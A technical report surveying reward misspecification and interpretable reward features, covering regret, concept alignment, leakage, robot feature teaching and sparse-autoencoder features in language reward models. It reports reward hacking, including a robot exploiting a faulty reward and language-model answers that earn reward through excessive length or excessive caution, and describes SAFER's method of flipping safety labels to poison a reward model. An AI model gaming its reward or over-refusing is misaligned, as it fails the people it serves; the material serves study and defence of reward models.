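A small calculation, also original to this report, shows that regret and variance are only loosely connected. The user who cares only about distance gets the reward z₁ + 0.5z₂. Suppose the arm can hold the cup 4 units from the laptop at table height, and can lift it one unit for each unit closer it moves to the laptop. The faulty reward is highest at a distance of 4, which is also what the user wants, so regret is zero.

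Now suppose that the arm can raise the cup three units higher for each unit of distance it gives up. It can then also hold the cup 12 units above the laptop at a distance of 0, where the faulty reward is 6 instead of 4. The robot moves the cup there, and the reward the user wanted falls from 4 to 0. The features, weights and variance of the error in the original data are the same in both cases.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains such jumps geometrically. It represents each policy (a rule for choosing actions) by how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a shape with flat sides and corners, and the total reward is a linear function on that shape, so some corner is always optimal. A slight change to the reward usually leaves the same corner optimal, but once the angle between the true and faulty rewards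 passes a critical value, the optimum jumps to another corner. In 19.3% of the paper's experiments in small simulated worlds, optimizing the faulty reward more strongly first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora found the same sensitivity when they changed the weights. In one navigation task, the user gave equal weight to a short path and a smooth one. Two estimates of those weights, (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), both had an alignment of 0.98, but the first achieved 98% of the best reward and the second 92%. When the goal was moved, the second was optimal and the first achieved 95%. Across their three planning problems, the average correlation between alignment and relative reward was only 0.41 to 0.45. They prove that unless alignment is exactly 1, it puts no limit on how much reward the user can lose.

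Accuracy at predicting preferences is an equally poor guide. Tien and colleagues trained rewards on 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three robot tasks, then trained robots on those rewards.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

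The learned rewards rated the failed behaviour above the successful behaviour, so poor training of the robots does not explain the failures. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Removing features that had nothing to do with the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved its performance. The comparisons were simulated, so these results do not depend on human inconsistency.

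A flaw in a reward does more harm when a system optimizes the reward harder. *Fidelity Regret* (2026) describes language models searching for designs that do well on an easily computed score. As the search intensified, average regret rose from 0.56 to 0.67 where the highest-scoring designs were poor, but fell from 0.31 to 0.20 where they were the best designs. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) accordingly concludes that a reward needs to be more faithful the harder a system optimizes it.

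However, some errors do no harm. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that giving the wrong reward to a poor answer usually matters little if the reward is still below the model's current average, because training moves the model away from that answer anyway. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help by keeping the model from settling on it before finding a better one. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the resulting improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even after they adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore some harmless errors.

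The effect of reward errors on rare answers depends on the optimization method. Shang and colleagues prove that such errors have a negligible effect on gradual training, although the answers must be exponentially rarer for the guarantee to cover longer training. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) studies a method that samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. When N is large, the sample is likely to include rare answers, and one with a mistakenly high reward can be selected.

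No disentanglement score measures regret, but some distances between whole reward functions come closer because they account for both the features and the weights. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced one called EPIC and proved an upper limit on regret that shrinks to zero as the distance does. *STARC* (2023) shows that EPIC provides no such limit under a different definition of worst-case regret, and proposes distances that followed this regret more closely in experiments. STARC distances require knowledge of how actions change the environment, a requirement EPIC was designed to avoid. Both also require the reward the user wanted, so researchers can calculate them in a test where that reward is known, but not for a real user whose wanted reward is unknown.

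A developer can still test for specific failures without a known target. *CriticHack* (2026) examined Robometer, a robot reward model that recognized the task but not which object the instruction named. Robometer's overall accuracy was not enough to tell whether a robot trained on it had learned to act on the wrong object. The paper recommends checking how a reward model scores the right action on the wrong object, and measuring outcomes during training with something other than the reward.

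## Matching features to the user's own concepts

Features that match an experimenter's list of factors perfectly can still mean nothing to a user who divides up the task differently. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue that features are interpretable only relative to a particular person. One of their examples is the word "intraepithelial", which a doctor may need in an explanation but which would baffle a patient.

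They also distinguish the factors that produce an observation from the concepts a person uses to describe it. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that most people know nothing about. People notice that it is red, but redness is not one of those processes. A network that recovered the biological factors exactly could get a perfect disentanglement score and still have features that a shopper wouldn't understand.

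### What alignment requires

Marconato and colleagues describe the naming of features as a kind of game. The person has a knob for each of their own concepts and watches the learned features on a display. They turn the knob for height, see which feature moves, and call that feature "height". The features are aligned with the person's concepts if names can pass from one to the other in this way without changing their meaning. Formally, every feature that the person has to read must take the form

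φⱼ = μⱼ(c, noise),

where c is one of the person's concepts, and the function μⱼ must meet two conditions:

1. While c stays fixed, changing anything else in the scene leaves the feature as it was.
2. As c increases, the average value of the feature always rises or always falls.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. The second makes alignment stricter, because a disentangled feature may transform its factor in any way at all. In the earlier example with four equally likely distances and heights, suppose that the height feature is correct, and that the distance feature depends only on distance but scrambles the order:

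| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

MIG and modularity are both 1, because mutual information does not depend on which value stands for which distance. DCI with a random forest can also reach 1 on all three of its scores, since a tree can learn the four values separately. Explicitness is 0.83, the same as for a perfect representation. But a reward with a positive weight on this feature ranks the distances 3, 1, 4, 2 from best to worst, and no weight makes the reward increase with distance. A person turning the distance knob up from 1 to 4 would see the feature fall, rise and fall again.

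The definition is lenient in other respects. It allows several copies of a concept, such as a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, because a person can trace each copy back to the same source. It also allows a feature that falls when its concept rises. A "height" feature with the wrong sign counts as aligned, even though it can make a robot lift the cup when the user wants it low. Users will notice the wrong sign if they adjust the feature, but not if they only read its name.

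Alignment also means that fewer examples are needed to name the features. Changing each concept once is enough to find its matching feature, so ten concepts need about ten examples. Marconato and colleagues estimate that without alignment, matching ℓ yes-or-no concepts may take up to 2^ℓ examples, or 1,024 for ten concepts.

They extend the definition to blocks of related concepts. Features may mix concepts within a block, as polar coordinates mix horizontal and vertical position, provided that the person can anticipate how the features will change. They leave it to user studies to determine which mixtures people can anticipate. Ross and colleagues' participant was confused by dials that moved a shape diagonally, much like a rotated coordinate system, which suggests that people may struggle to anticipate even simple mixtures.

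Perfect alignment does not guarantee understanding, since people may be inattentive or have too much information to take in. Marconato and colleagues don't consider it strictly necessary either, because people can communicate without agreeing exactly on what their words mean, and concepts that never appear in an explanation need not be aligned. Leaving unused concepts unaligned seems riskier in reward design, because a person may later want to put weight on a feature that previously had none.

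### Estimating alignment

*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, offers a practical estimate. It describes a classifier built on a variational autoencoder. The features for named concepts feed a linear classifier, and the remaining features only help to reconstruct the picture. Some training examples have concept labels.

The researchers estimate alignment by calculating DCI's disentanglement score with a linear predictor. If a weighted sum of the features recovers each concept accurately and each feature contributes to only one concept, the features must be separate and in the right order. Features can also be separate and in the right order without meeting these conditions, because a feature can rise steadily with its concept along a curve that a straight line fits badly.

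The score also has to be read alongside the linear predictor's accuracy. A lasso would give the scrambled distance feature no weight, because its correlation with distance is zero. DCI's average would then exclude the feature, and the score could stay at 1. The GlanceNets experiments report the predictor's accuracy alongside the alignment score.

GlanceNets were compared with a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts and then bases its answer on those alone. The comparisons used three image data sets, with concept labels on 1% to 100% of the examples. GlanceNets were better aligned with the concepts in 13 of 15 comparisons, by up to 15% on pictures of simple shapes, and classified about as accurately in 14.

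No users took part, so the experiments relied on an assumption about what a user's concepts are. Marconato and colleagues explicitly assume that some of the factors that generate the data stand in for the concepts in the user's head. This is plausible for the shape and position of a simple object or a celebrity's hair colour, but their 2023 paper calls the assumption a major shortcoming of GlanceNets because interpretability requires a match with the person's vocabulary. Fokkema and colleagues' guarantee for matching features to concepts from few labels relies on a similar assumption, that the concepts are reordered and individually transformed versions of the true causal variables.

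The 2023 paper recommends testing the two conditions separately. An existing disentanglement metric can check the first. For the second, the experimenter changes one concept at a time and calculates the rank correlation between the squared change in the concept and the squared change in the features.

Robotics has a different measure. The survey by Bobu and colleagues defines the alignment between a robot's features φ_R and a human's features φ_H as

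alignment = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ × (number of robot features),

where the sum runs over situations, F is the best linear translation from one set to the other, and λ sets the penalty for extra features. The table applies these ideas to the cup. The rank correlation and the linear fit are for distance, and the linear fit is the share of its variation that a weighted sum of the features explains.

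| Features | MIG | Rank correlation | Linear fit | Aligned, by the 2023 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| distance; height | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| minus distance; height | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| distance squared; height | 1 | 0.93 | 0.97 | yes |
| distance scrambled; height | 1 | −0.90 | 0 | no |
| sum; difference | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |

The survey's measure scores the sum and difference as highly as the separate features, so if a person will read the raw features, the measure also needs a check for mixing. None of the three numbers shows that the second row has the wrong sign.

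### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a feature carries information beyond the concept it is named after. Training on concept labels does not prevent it, and the usual check, measuring how accurately the feature predicts its label, may not detect it.

Suppose a network learns a feature named "height" from labels that say only whether the cup is high or low. Its output is a number between 0 and 1, which counts as "high" above 0.5:

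| Cup | Feature named "height" |
|---|---|
| low, near the laptop | 0.05 |
| low, far from the laptop | 0.10 |
| high, near the laptop | 0.90 |
| high, far from the laptop | 0.95 |

The feature predicts every label correctly, but its exact value also depends on whether the cup is near or far from the laptop. If a user gives the feature a weight of −10 to keep the cup low, lifting the cup lowers the reward by 8.5, and moving it away from the laptop lowers the reward by 0.5. The user didn't specify this small distance penalty, and a larger weight would increase it.

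Some researchers blame leakage on the use of continuous numbers for yes-or-no concepts. Rounding the feature to 0 or 1 would remove the leak in this example, but it does not help if the network relies on the wrong evidence. Fokkema and colleagues describe a network that learns the concept "cow" from Swiss photographs and comes to associate it with mountains. Even when rounded, that feature may indicate a cow in an empty Alpine meadow.

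To measure leakage, Marconato and colleagues choose a label Y that depends only on things the features should not carry. They vary those things independently of the named concepts, so that an ordinary correlation between height and distance doesn't count as a leak. They then compare the best possible predictor of Y that sees the features with the best one that doesn't:

leakage = average log-likelihood with the features − average log-likelihood without them.

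If the network always gives the same output for the same input, this equals the mutual information between the features and Y. With "near or far" as the label, the height feature above leaks 1 bit, which is all the information in the label.

Marconato and colleagues prove that features with no information about the excluded factors have zero leakage. They are wrong to claim the converse, that zero leakage means the features have no such information. The data-processing inequality they cite for it gives only an upper bound on leakage. As a counterexample, suppose a height feature also records whether the cup's distance is odd or even. If the distance is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, knowing whether it is odd or even doesn't help predict whether the cup is near (1 or 2) or far (3 or 4), so leakage for that label is zero. A developer who wants to rule out leaks should therefore try several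 labels, or predict the excluded factor itself.

The GlanceNets experiments measure leakage more simply, as twice the difference between a classifier's accuracy and 50%. A linear classifier can use only a single cut-off on the height feature, so it identifies "far" with 75% accuracy, which gives 50% leakage, but a more flexible classifier would reveal 100%.

In one experiment, networks learned the concepts "4" and "5" from fully labelled pictures of those two handwritten digits. A classifier then used the two concepts to predict whether other digits were odd or even, which the concepts should not reveal. The concept bottleneck model leaked about 28%, meaning that the classifier was right about 64% of the time. In a second experiment, networks learned the shape, size and rotation of objects that stayed near the centre of the picture. At test time the objects moved, and a classifier had to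 predict their position from the learned concepts. The bottleneck model leaked 80% in this experiment.

GlanceNets leaked about 2% in the first test and almost nothing in the second because they give random answers to unfamiliar inputs. During training, the network measures how far each example lies from the typical example of its class and how well it reconstructs the example, then sets thresholds that 95% of the training examples pass. In the digit test, about 85% of the pictures fell outside the thresholds and got random answers. Without the thresholds, leakage rose to around 30% and 98%, no better than the bottleneck model's.

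The features themselves therefore still leaked, even though the training method encourages alignment. Alignment in the training data did not carry over to new kinds of pictures. Refusal is also harder to apply to a reward, which has to give a number to every situation the system reaches, including unfamiliar ones. A robot could stop and ask a person instead, but the experiments did not test this.

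### A reward model built on named concepts

The concept-bottleneck reward model by Laguna and colleagues applies the bottleneck idea to chatbot answers. A language model, LLaMA-2 7B, turns the prompt and answer into numbers. From these, a small network estimates the answer's score on each of ten named concepts, along with how uncertain each estimate is. A second small network reads only the prompt and sets the weights, so that

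reward = w(prompt) · c(prompt, answer).

The weights can therefore differ between prompts. Verbosity might count in favour of an answer when someone asks for a detailed explanation, and against it when they want a yes or no. This is more flexible than one fixed list of weights, but an auditor has to inspect the weights on many prompts to know how verbosity affects the reward.

The model learns from two kinds of comparison: which of two answers people prefer overall, and which is better on a given concept. Labelling every pair on all ten concepts is expensive, so the system chooses which labels to request. Its best method is expected information gain, which estimates how much a label would reduce the model's uncertainty:

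gain = H(average prediction) − average H(prediction),

where H is entropy and the averages run over plausible versions of the model. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order.) Suppose two versions of the model consider whether answer A is more coherent than answer B. If both say 50%, the gain is 0, because they agree that the question is a toss-up. If one says 90% and the other 10%, the average is again 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each version is fairly sure of itself, with an entropy of 0.47 bits. The gain is 0.53 bits, so this label is worth buying.

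Laguna and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. Over five runs, accuracy on the concepts rose fastest with expected information gain. A method that combined uncertainty with each concept's influence on the reward came second, and choosing the concepts with the most uncertain scores helped little. All the methods predicted preferences about equally well. The advantage of expected information gain disappeared when they used a newer language model, LLaMA-3 8B, which had probably seen UltraFeedback in training. The model's internal activity already correlated strongly with the concepts.

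These results are about labeling effort and don't show whether the concepts mean what their names suggest. Laguna and colleagues computed the preference labels as a weighted sum of ten concept scores supplied by a language model based on GPT-4o, so the ten concepts are guaranteed to be enough to explain every preference. Real people might care about something that is not on the list. A bottleneck model trained on their choices could then learn to encode the missing information in one of the named concepts, because this would improve its predictions.

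Laguna and colleagues acknowledge that concept bottlenecks can leak and cite a 2025 information-theoretic measure of leakage. They report no leakage measurement for their own model, and no test in which people read, edited or audited the reward.

### Features that people teach to robots

A more direct way to match a person's concepts is to let the person teach those concepts to the robot. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), the teaching starts when a person pushes the robot off its path and none of the robot's existing features can explain the push. The robot then asks for feature traces, in which the person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is high to a place where it is low.

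The feature should fall steadily along a trace, so every pair of positions on it provides a comparison. A trace of 39 positions, the average in the experiments, gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, with feature values in place of rewards. Further comparisons train the network to give all traces about the same starting value and about the same ending value. Ten traces provide 7,500 comparisons in total.

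Traces directly teach the network the second condition for alignment, because the person shows the direction in which the feature increases. Whether the network learns the first condition depends on which traces the person gives. If the person always lowers the arm while moving it away from the laptop, the network can't distinguish distance from height and may learn a mixture of the two. Bobu and colleagues therefore advise starting traces at different heights and moving in all directions.

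Networks given both the positions and the orientation of the arm learned accidental correlations between them, so the main results come from networks given only one or the other. Limiting the inputs this way works if someone already knows which ones matter to the feature.

The first experiments used expert teachers and a real robot arm with seven joints. The researchers compared the learned features with the true formulas at 10,000 random positions, many of them far from any trace. Five of the six features closely resembled their formulas. The most complex one, which penalized passing between two objects, captured only the general shape of its formula.

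The user study had 12 participants, all with technical backgrounds. Because of the pandemic, they used a cursor to move a simulated arm. After practising on one feature, they gave ten traces apiece for each of three others: distance from the table, distance from the laptop, and distance from the human, weighted more heavily in front of the person than to the side. Features learned from these traces had far smaller errors than untrained networks. Their errors did not differ significantly from those of the experts' features (p = 0.096), but with 12 participants this is weak evidence that the two are equally good, and the researchers expect some loss of quality.

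They then learned rewards from the participants' features, using experts' corrections to set the weights. They compared this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a whole reward from demonstrations. That method received expert demonstrations on the real robot, which should have helped, but its rewards were still significantly further from the true ones.

Participants who did better than average on all three features were also more certain, before seeing any results, that the robot had learned correctly. This is relevant to whether people can tell if a feature is right. Several participants blamed the software for their difficulties, and one wrote that "the interface makes it difficult to give those exact traces".

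The researchers told the participants which features to teach, so the study shows that people can teach a concept someone has defined for them, but not that they can identify and teach the concept behind their own discomfort with a robot's behaviour. Bobu and colleagues note that some concepts, such as comfort, may be too abstract for a person to know where to start a trace.

The benefit of taught features depends on their quality. The survey by Bobu and colleagues reports that expert-taught features had only a third of the alignment error of the raw input (positions and orientations, with no learned features), but noisy features had about as much error as the raw input. The noise came partly from the simulator and partly from novice teachers, and the advantage shrank most when many of the features were noisy. Errors in each taught feature carry over into the reward. The 2021 reward tests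 looked better partly because each reward needed only one taught feature, and the others were hand-written.

### Learning from judgements of similarity

People may be unable to break down what they care about into features they can teach one by one. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead shows a person three robot movements and asks the easier question of which two are most similar. The person may judge two movements similar, even if they look different, because both keep a cup low and far from a laptop.

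The answers train a network to place similar movements close together. If the person picks movements A and B and leaves out N, the training loss is

max(d(A, B) − d(A, N) + α, 0) + max(d(B, A) − d(B, N) + α, 0),

where d is the squared distance between two movements' features and α is a safety margin. The loss is zero once A and B are closer to each other than either is to N, by at least the margin. The robot then learns each user's reward from comparisons, on top of the shared features.

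Similarity judgements can show which properties matter, but they can't separate those properties into individual features. Rotating all the features together leaves every distance d in feature space unchanged. The sum and difference of the cup's distance and height, each divided by √2, therefore fit a person's answers exactly as well as distance and height do. SIRL may give an algorithm a better starting point without producing individual features that a person can interpret.

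In simulation, the person's answers came from four known features, such as the distance from a laptop and whether the cup was upright. The survey's reanalysis compares SIRL with an unsupervised variational autoencoder on a simulated arm, where each movement is represented by 2,037 numbers. With enough similarity answers, SIRL's features aligned better with the four known ones than the autoencoder's features or the raw input did. The autoencoder did no better than the raw input, or slightly worse. SIRL's alignment was also low when it had too few answers. The autoencoder did better in a much simpler grid world, because the factors there are easier to disentangle.

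SIRL's advantage was much smaller with real people, but still statistically significant. Bobu and colleagues attribute this partly to the interface, which made the movements hard to analyse. Some participants also struggled to decide how much each property should count towards similarity. A movement might, for example, keep a cup at the right height but the wrong distance. The method assumes that people can judge similarity without consulting their preferences, but these reports suggest that they can't always.

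### Adding a learned feature to hand-written ones

In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) started with four hand-written features for a simulated car: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding collisions. A neural network then learned one more feature for each user from that user's choices between pairs of trajectories, without any questions about concepts.

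Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions chosen for them, 70 used to train the network and 30 to select the best training runs. They also all answered the same 75 test questions. The extra feature improved accuracy on the test questions for every driver except the one whose choices the hand-written features already predicted best. The reported gains range from 2% to 21%, but it is unclear whether these are percentage points or relative improvements.

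The gains show that the four hand-written features had missed something, but not that the new feature has a meaning. Its network takes four inputs, so the researchers could plot it only in slices, varying one input while holding the rest fixed. For the first driver, one slice had a sharp peak where the car drives straight ahead. This peak overlaps with the hand-written heading feature, so the weight on "heading" no longer shows how much that driver's reward depends on heading.

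Katz and colleagues tried more than one learned feature and found the extra ones redundant, because a single feature could already capture many aspects of driving. This is convenient for prediction, but a person reading the reward sees four clearly named features and a fifth that covers whatever the others left out.

### When people's concepts differ or change

One objection to this approach is that people do not share one fixed set of concepts. Two users might both want the cup "low", one meaning close to the table and the other close to whatever is underneath it. These concepts agree when the cup is over a bare table but differ when it is over a stack of books. A feature aligned with the first user's concept would then mislead the second user, and a test over a bare table would not reveal the problem.

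Some apparent disagreement about a concept is only a difference in how much weight it gets. Bobu, Liu and colleagues describe a user who wants a full mug kept away from the laptop, but an espresso kept close to it to leave the rest of the table free. The concept of distance from the laptop is the same in both cases, and only its weight changes. Shared features with separate weights can handle this, but not users who mean different things by the same word. A model trained on preferences alone may not distinguish a difference in weight from a difference in meaning.

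The survey suggests giving the robot every feature that any of its users needs, aligning it with each person separately, or starting from a shared set and adapting it. A larger shared set is more likely to contain each user's concepts, but it gives each user more features to read. The survey also points out that a person's concepts may change for good reason, since a robot might know something useful about the task that the person doesn't and teach them a new concept.

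The objection probably matters more for a concept like helpfulness than for a distance, which people can point to. The participants in the feature-trace study taught distances fairly well, although they had all received the same definitions. When a single language model labels helpfulness, as in Laguna and colleagues' experiment, high concept accuracy means agreement with that model's labels.

The 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues likewise argues that labels from crowd workers, online collections and language models are not guaranteed to match a particular person's concepts. It proposes training on these general labels first, then adjusting the features with a few labels from the actual user, preferably for the concepts that are least well aligned. Finding those concepts requires estimating alignment before the user has provided any labels, and the paper leaves open how to do that.

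## Readable features in language reward models

Most language reward models have no named concepts, and people cannot read their internal quantities directly. Several research groups have used sparse autoencoders to find features in these models and then had another language model name them. Only a small part of the evidence for these names comes from people, although the named features can look like a list of reasons for each score.

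### From a response to a sum of contributions

A language reward model splits the prompt and response into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called a hidden state. To score the response, the model usually takes the last layer's hidden state h for the final token and computes

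R = w·h + b.

This is already a weighted sum, but a single entry of h usually helps represent many unrelated things, so a reader learns little from its weight.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites h in terms of a much longer list of features. Its encoder computes the activity fᵢ of every feature. In a common version, it then keeps only the k largest activities and sets the others to zero. Its decoder has a direction dᵢ for each feature, which is a list of numbers as long as h, and rebuilds the hidden state as

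h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant.

Putting this into the reward formula gives

R ≈ (w·d₁)f₁ + (w·d₂)f₂ + … + constant.

Each feature now has a fixed weight, w·dᵢ, and its contribution to a particular score is that weight times its activity.

Suppose, for illustration, that h has only two entries and w = (2, −1). A feature with direction (1, 0) has a weight of 2, and one with direction (0.6, 0.8) has a weight of 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If their activities are 3 and 5, they contribute 6 and 2, for a score of 8. The rebuilt hidden state is (6, 4). If the real one is (6.5, 4), the real score is 9, and the missing 1 belongs to no feature. To keep this gap small, *IR³* trains the autoencoder with an additional penalty:

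loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(w·h − w·ĥ)²,

where ĥ is the rebuilt hidden state and λ sets the strength of the penalty on errors that change the reward.

The substitution works only if the autoencoder sits directly before the linear step. If more layers follow, they can combine features nonlinearly, so a feature no longer has a single weight.

### How the methods differ

Zhang and colleagues built SARM, which computes the score directly from the features by using them as the input to the linear step.

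1. They run a Llama 3 model on about a billion tokens of general text and record the middle layer's hidden state at the last token of each sentence. They expect this token to reflect the meaning of the whole sentence and not just one word.
2. They train an autoencoder on these hidden states, with 16 times as many features as the hidden state has entries. For the 8-billion-parameter model this makes 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active at once.
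3. They discard the decoder and all the layers above the middle one, and connect the features to a new linear step, so that R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … exactly.
4. They train the weights and the layers below the autoencoder on about 80,000 comparisons, while keeping the encoder fixed.
5. They run the finished model on a different set of comparisons and collect passages that activate each feature. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then describes what the passages have in common.

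Step 4 weakens the case that the features are clear. The autoencoder learned its features from the original hidden states, but the layers that produce those states then change, so a feature may come to respond to something else. GPT-4o's descriptions apply to the final features, but the general argument that sparse training yields clean features applies only to the original ones.

A reader interpreting a SARM score also has to consider up to 192 feature contributions. That number could probably be much lower. RewardBench 2 tests how well reward models pick the better answer, and cutting the limit on active features from 144 to 48 in a smaller model lowered its score only from 62.5 to 62.0.

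Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, examine an existing reward model instead of building a new one. They trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons concerned with safety and placed an autoencoder three-quarters of the way up the stack. Further layers follow, so the method does not split the reward into a sum. Instead, it ranks features by how differently they respond to chosen and rejected answers:

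s = (activity in chosen − activity in rejected) / (activity in chosen + activity in rejected + constant).

GPT-4o then rated the top-ranked features from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety. The researchers kept 32 features rated 5.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses ready-made autoencoders for the Gemma and Llama language models. It selects the 128 features whose activation frequency most favours preferred answers and the 128 whose frequency most favours rejected ones. It then measures how far the hidden state extends along each feature's direction, and a small neural network turns these 256 measurements into a score. Because the network is nonlinear, the features have no fixed weights. The measurements also differ from the features' activations, most of which are exactly zero for any given answer. A description of when a feature is active may therefore not fit the number that SparseRM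 uses.

*IR³* deals with a chatbot whose reward function is unavailable. The researchers show a network one answer from the chatbot and four from the same model before preference training, and train it to give the chatbot's answer the highest reward. In tests with five known reward models, the rank correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They then split the reconstructed reward into contributions and look for features behind reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what people wanted. For each feature they compute

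H = (average contribution in hacked answers − usual average) / usual standard deviation,

and flag features that raise the reward on hacked answers and have an H above 2. This takes roughly 100 to 500 examples of the fault, so an auditor has to know what kind of fault to look for.

Sparse features can also serve as controls during preference training. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) trains an adapter, a small add-on network, on the UltraFeedback comparisons to steer these features.

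### Names written by a language model

Zhang and colleagues print several SARM features with their weights, which have the signs a reader would hope for, such as +0.00080 for "Calculations and programming" and −0.00088 for "Harmful actions and advice". But some of the passages listed under the features fit their names poorly. One passage under "Ethical considerations" is a stock closing line that invites further questions, and the same sentence about reusable code appears under both "Calculations and programming" and "General advice". Zhang and colleagues selected these examples and did not test the names with people. They acknowledge that nothing in the training guarantees that features match concepts people want.

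In SAFER, a feature's name and sign sometimes conflict. The top-ranked feature has s = 0.59, so it is more active in the chosen answers, yet GPT-4o describes it as content that engages in or promotes harm. Perhaps it responds to mentions of harm, which are common in refusals. Shi and colleagues list another feature as unsafe, although GPT-4o's description is about promoting respect, consent and safety. In one of its example pairs, the rejected answer refuses to give tips for a video game, so the feature may respond to excessive caution. An auditor who saw only the names and signs could conclude that the reward model rewards harm and penalizes safety.

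For SparseRM, Liu and colleagues looked up the ten most prominent features for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They printed four descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database of features, including "Negation or disagreement" and "WRONG, untrue remarks". They take these as signs that the language model has an internal mechanism for judging whether a statement is correct. The negation feature may have a simpler explanation, since a true answer to a misleading question often denies something. Liu and colleagues did not test the descriptions with people.

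*IR³* reports 22 flagged features for excessive length and 19 for excessive caution, with themes such as redundant restatement and refusal templates. GPT-4o named each feature from the 100 passages that activated it most, but all of them came from hacked answers. In the length experiment, the passages were therefore mostly long-winded, and GPT-4o might have suggested similar names for almost any feature active in them. The names also don't describe what the features do in ordinary answers. This paper has no human test either.

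### Naming the components of preferences

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) obtain features without an autoencoder. They arrange people's choices in a grid, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. They factorize the grid into shared features and individual weights, as in the reward that Barreto and colleagues use. They note that the factorization is not unique, since mixtures of these features would fit just as well.

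To label the features, the researchers first compute the features' principal components. The first component is the direction along which answers vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest variation uncorrelated with the earlier ones. They then give GPT-4 the answers at the two extremes of a component, and it suggests how they differ. Its labels include "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

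A language model simulated the 84 users in this experiment, each with two of 14 traits, such as a preference for verbose or humorous answers. Shenfeld and colleagues had chosen the traits themselves, so they could compare the labels with them, and they found that some labels matched. This is stronger evidence than a few attractive examples from a model whose true factors are unknown.

Principal components can still mix properties that people would keep apart. If the cup's distance and height have the same variance and tend to rise together, the two components are their sum and their difference. The cup is far and high at one extreme of the first component, and near and low at the other. A labeller might reasonably call this component "far vs. near" and leave out the height. The same could happen with formality and length if formal answers tend to be longer.

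### What people checked

Shi and colleagues had human annotators and GPT-4o each rate 500 randomly chosen SAFER features for relevance to safety. The two ratings matched for more than 80% of the features and never differed by more than two points. This supports using GPT-4o to find features related to safety, but it doesn't establish that the feature descriptions are accurate. Unsafe content and refusals also both get a 5 on the scale. A feature that responds to bomb-making instructions would get the same rating as one that responds to refusals to provide them, although the two should affect the reward in opposite ways.

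In the study by Shenfeld and colleagues, 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's feature weights, and the other 15 tested whether the volunteer preferred a personalized answer to the standard one from GPT-4o. Volunteers preferred the personalized answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%), so features learned from simulated users can help predict what real people like. But the volunteers judged only the answers, so the result would be the same even if every feature's label were wrong.

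Some studies come closer to testing descriptions, but they used features from ordinary language models, not reward models. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of descriptions for 40 features. One researcher's pass-or-fail verdicts agreed with an automated score on 38 features, and the other's on 37. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated a language model's procedure of explaining features and predicting their activity. Across 30 features, their judgements matched the model's 97.3% of the time.

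### Editing features and data

Changing a feature or its weight can show whether the feature affects the reward. Zhang and colleagues chose the SARM feature most associated with preferred answers to safety questions and multiplied its weight by a constant. On a different dataset, rewards for good answers to safety questions rose, while other rewards barely changed.

Much of this result follows from arithmetic, because multiplying weight wᵢ by c adds (c − 1)wᵢfᵢ to the reward of every answer, and this change is largest where the feature is most active. The experiment also shows that the feature remains specific to good safety answers in new data. But a feature that responded only to apologetic phrasing could produce the same pattern if most of the good answers were polite refusals.

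The result of the equivalent test in SAFER depends less on arithmetic, because several layers separate the feature from the score. Multiplying one feature's activity by five raised the rewards of chosen answers by an average of 1.04 across 20 safety comparisons and 0.02 across 20 ordinary chat comparisons. This fits the feature's description, which includes refusing to take part in harmful activities, though the samples are small.

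Shi and colleagues also used the 32 safety features to decide which training data to corrupt. They scored each comparison by how strongly the chosen answer showed the safe features and lacked the unsafe ones, compared with the rejected answer. They then reversed the labels of the top 5% and trained a new reward model. The table gives the accuracy of the smaller of their two models for each way of selecting which comparisons to reverse.

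| How they chose the labels to reverse | Safety accuracy | Chat accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| By difference in reward | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| By GPT-4o-mini's scores | 91.9% | 76.8% |
| By SAFER's features | 71.8% | 91.3% |

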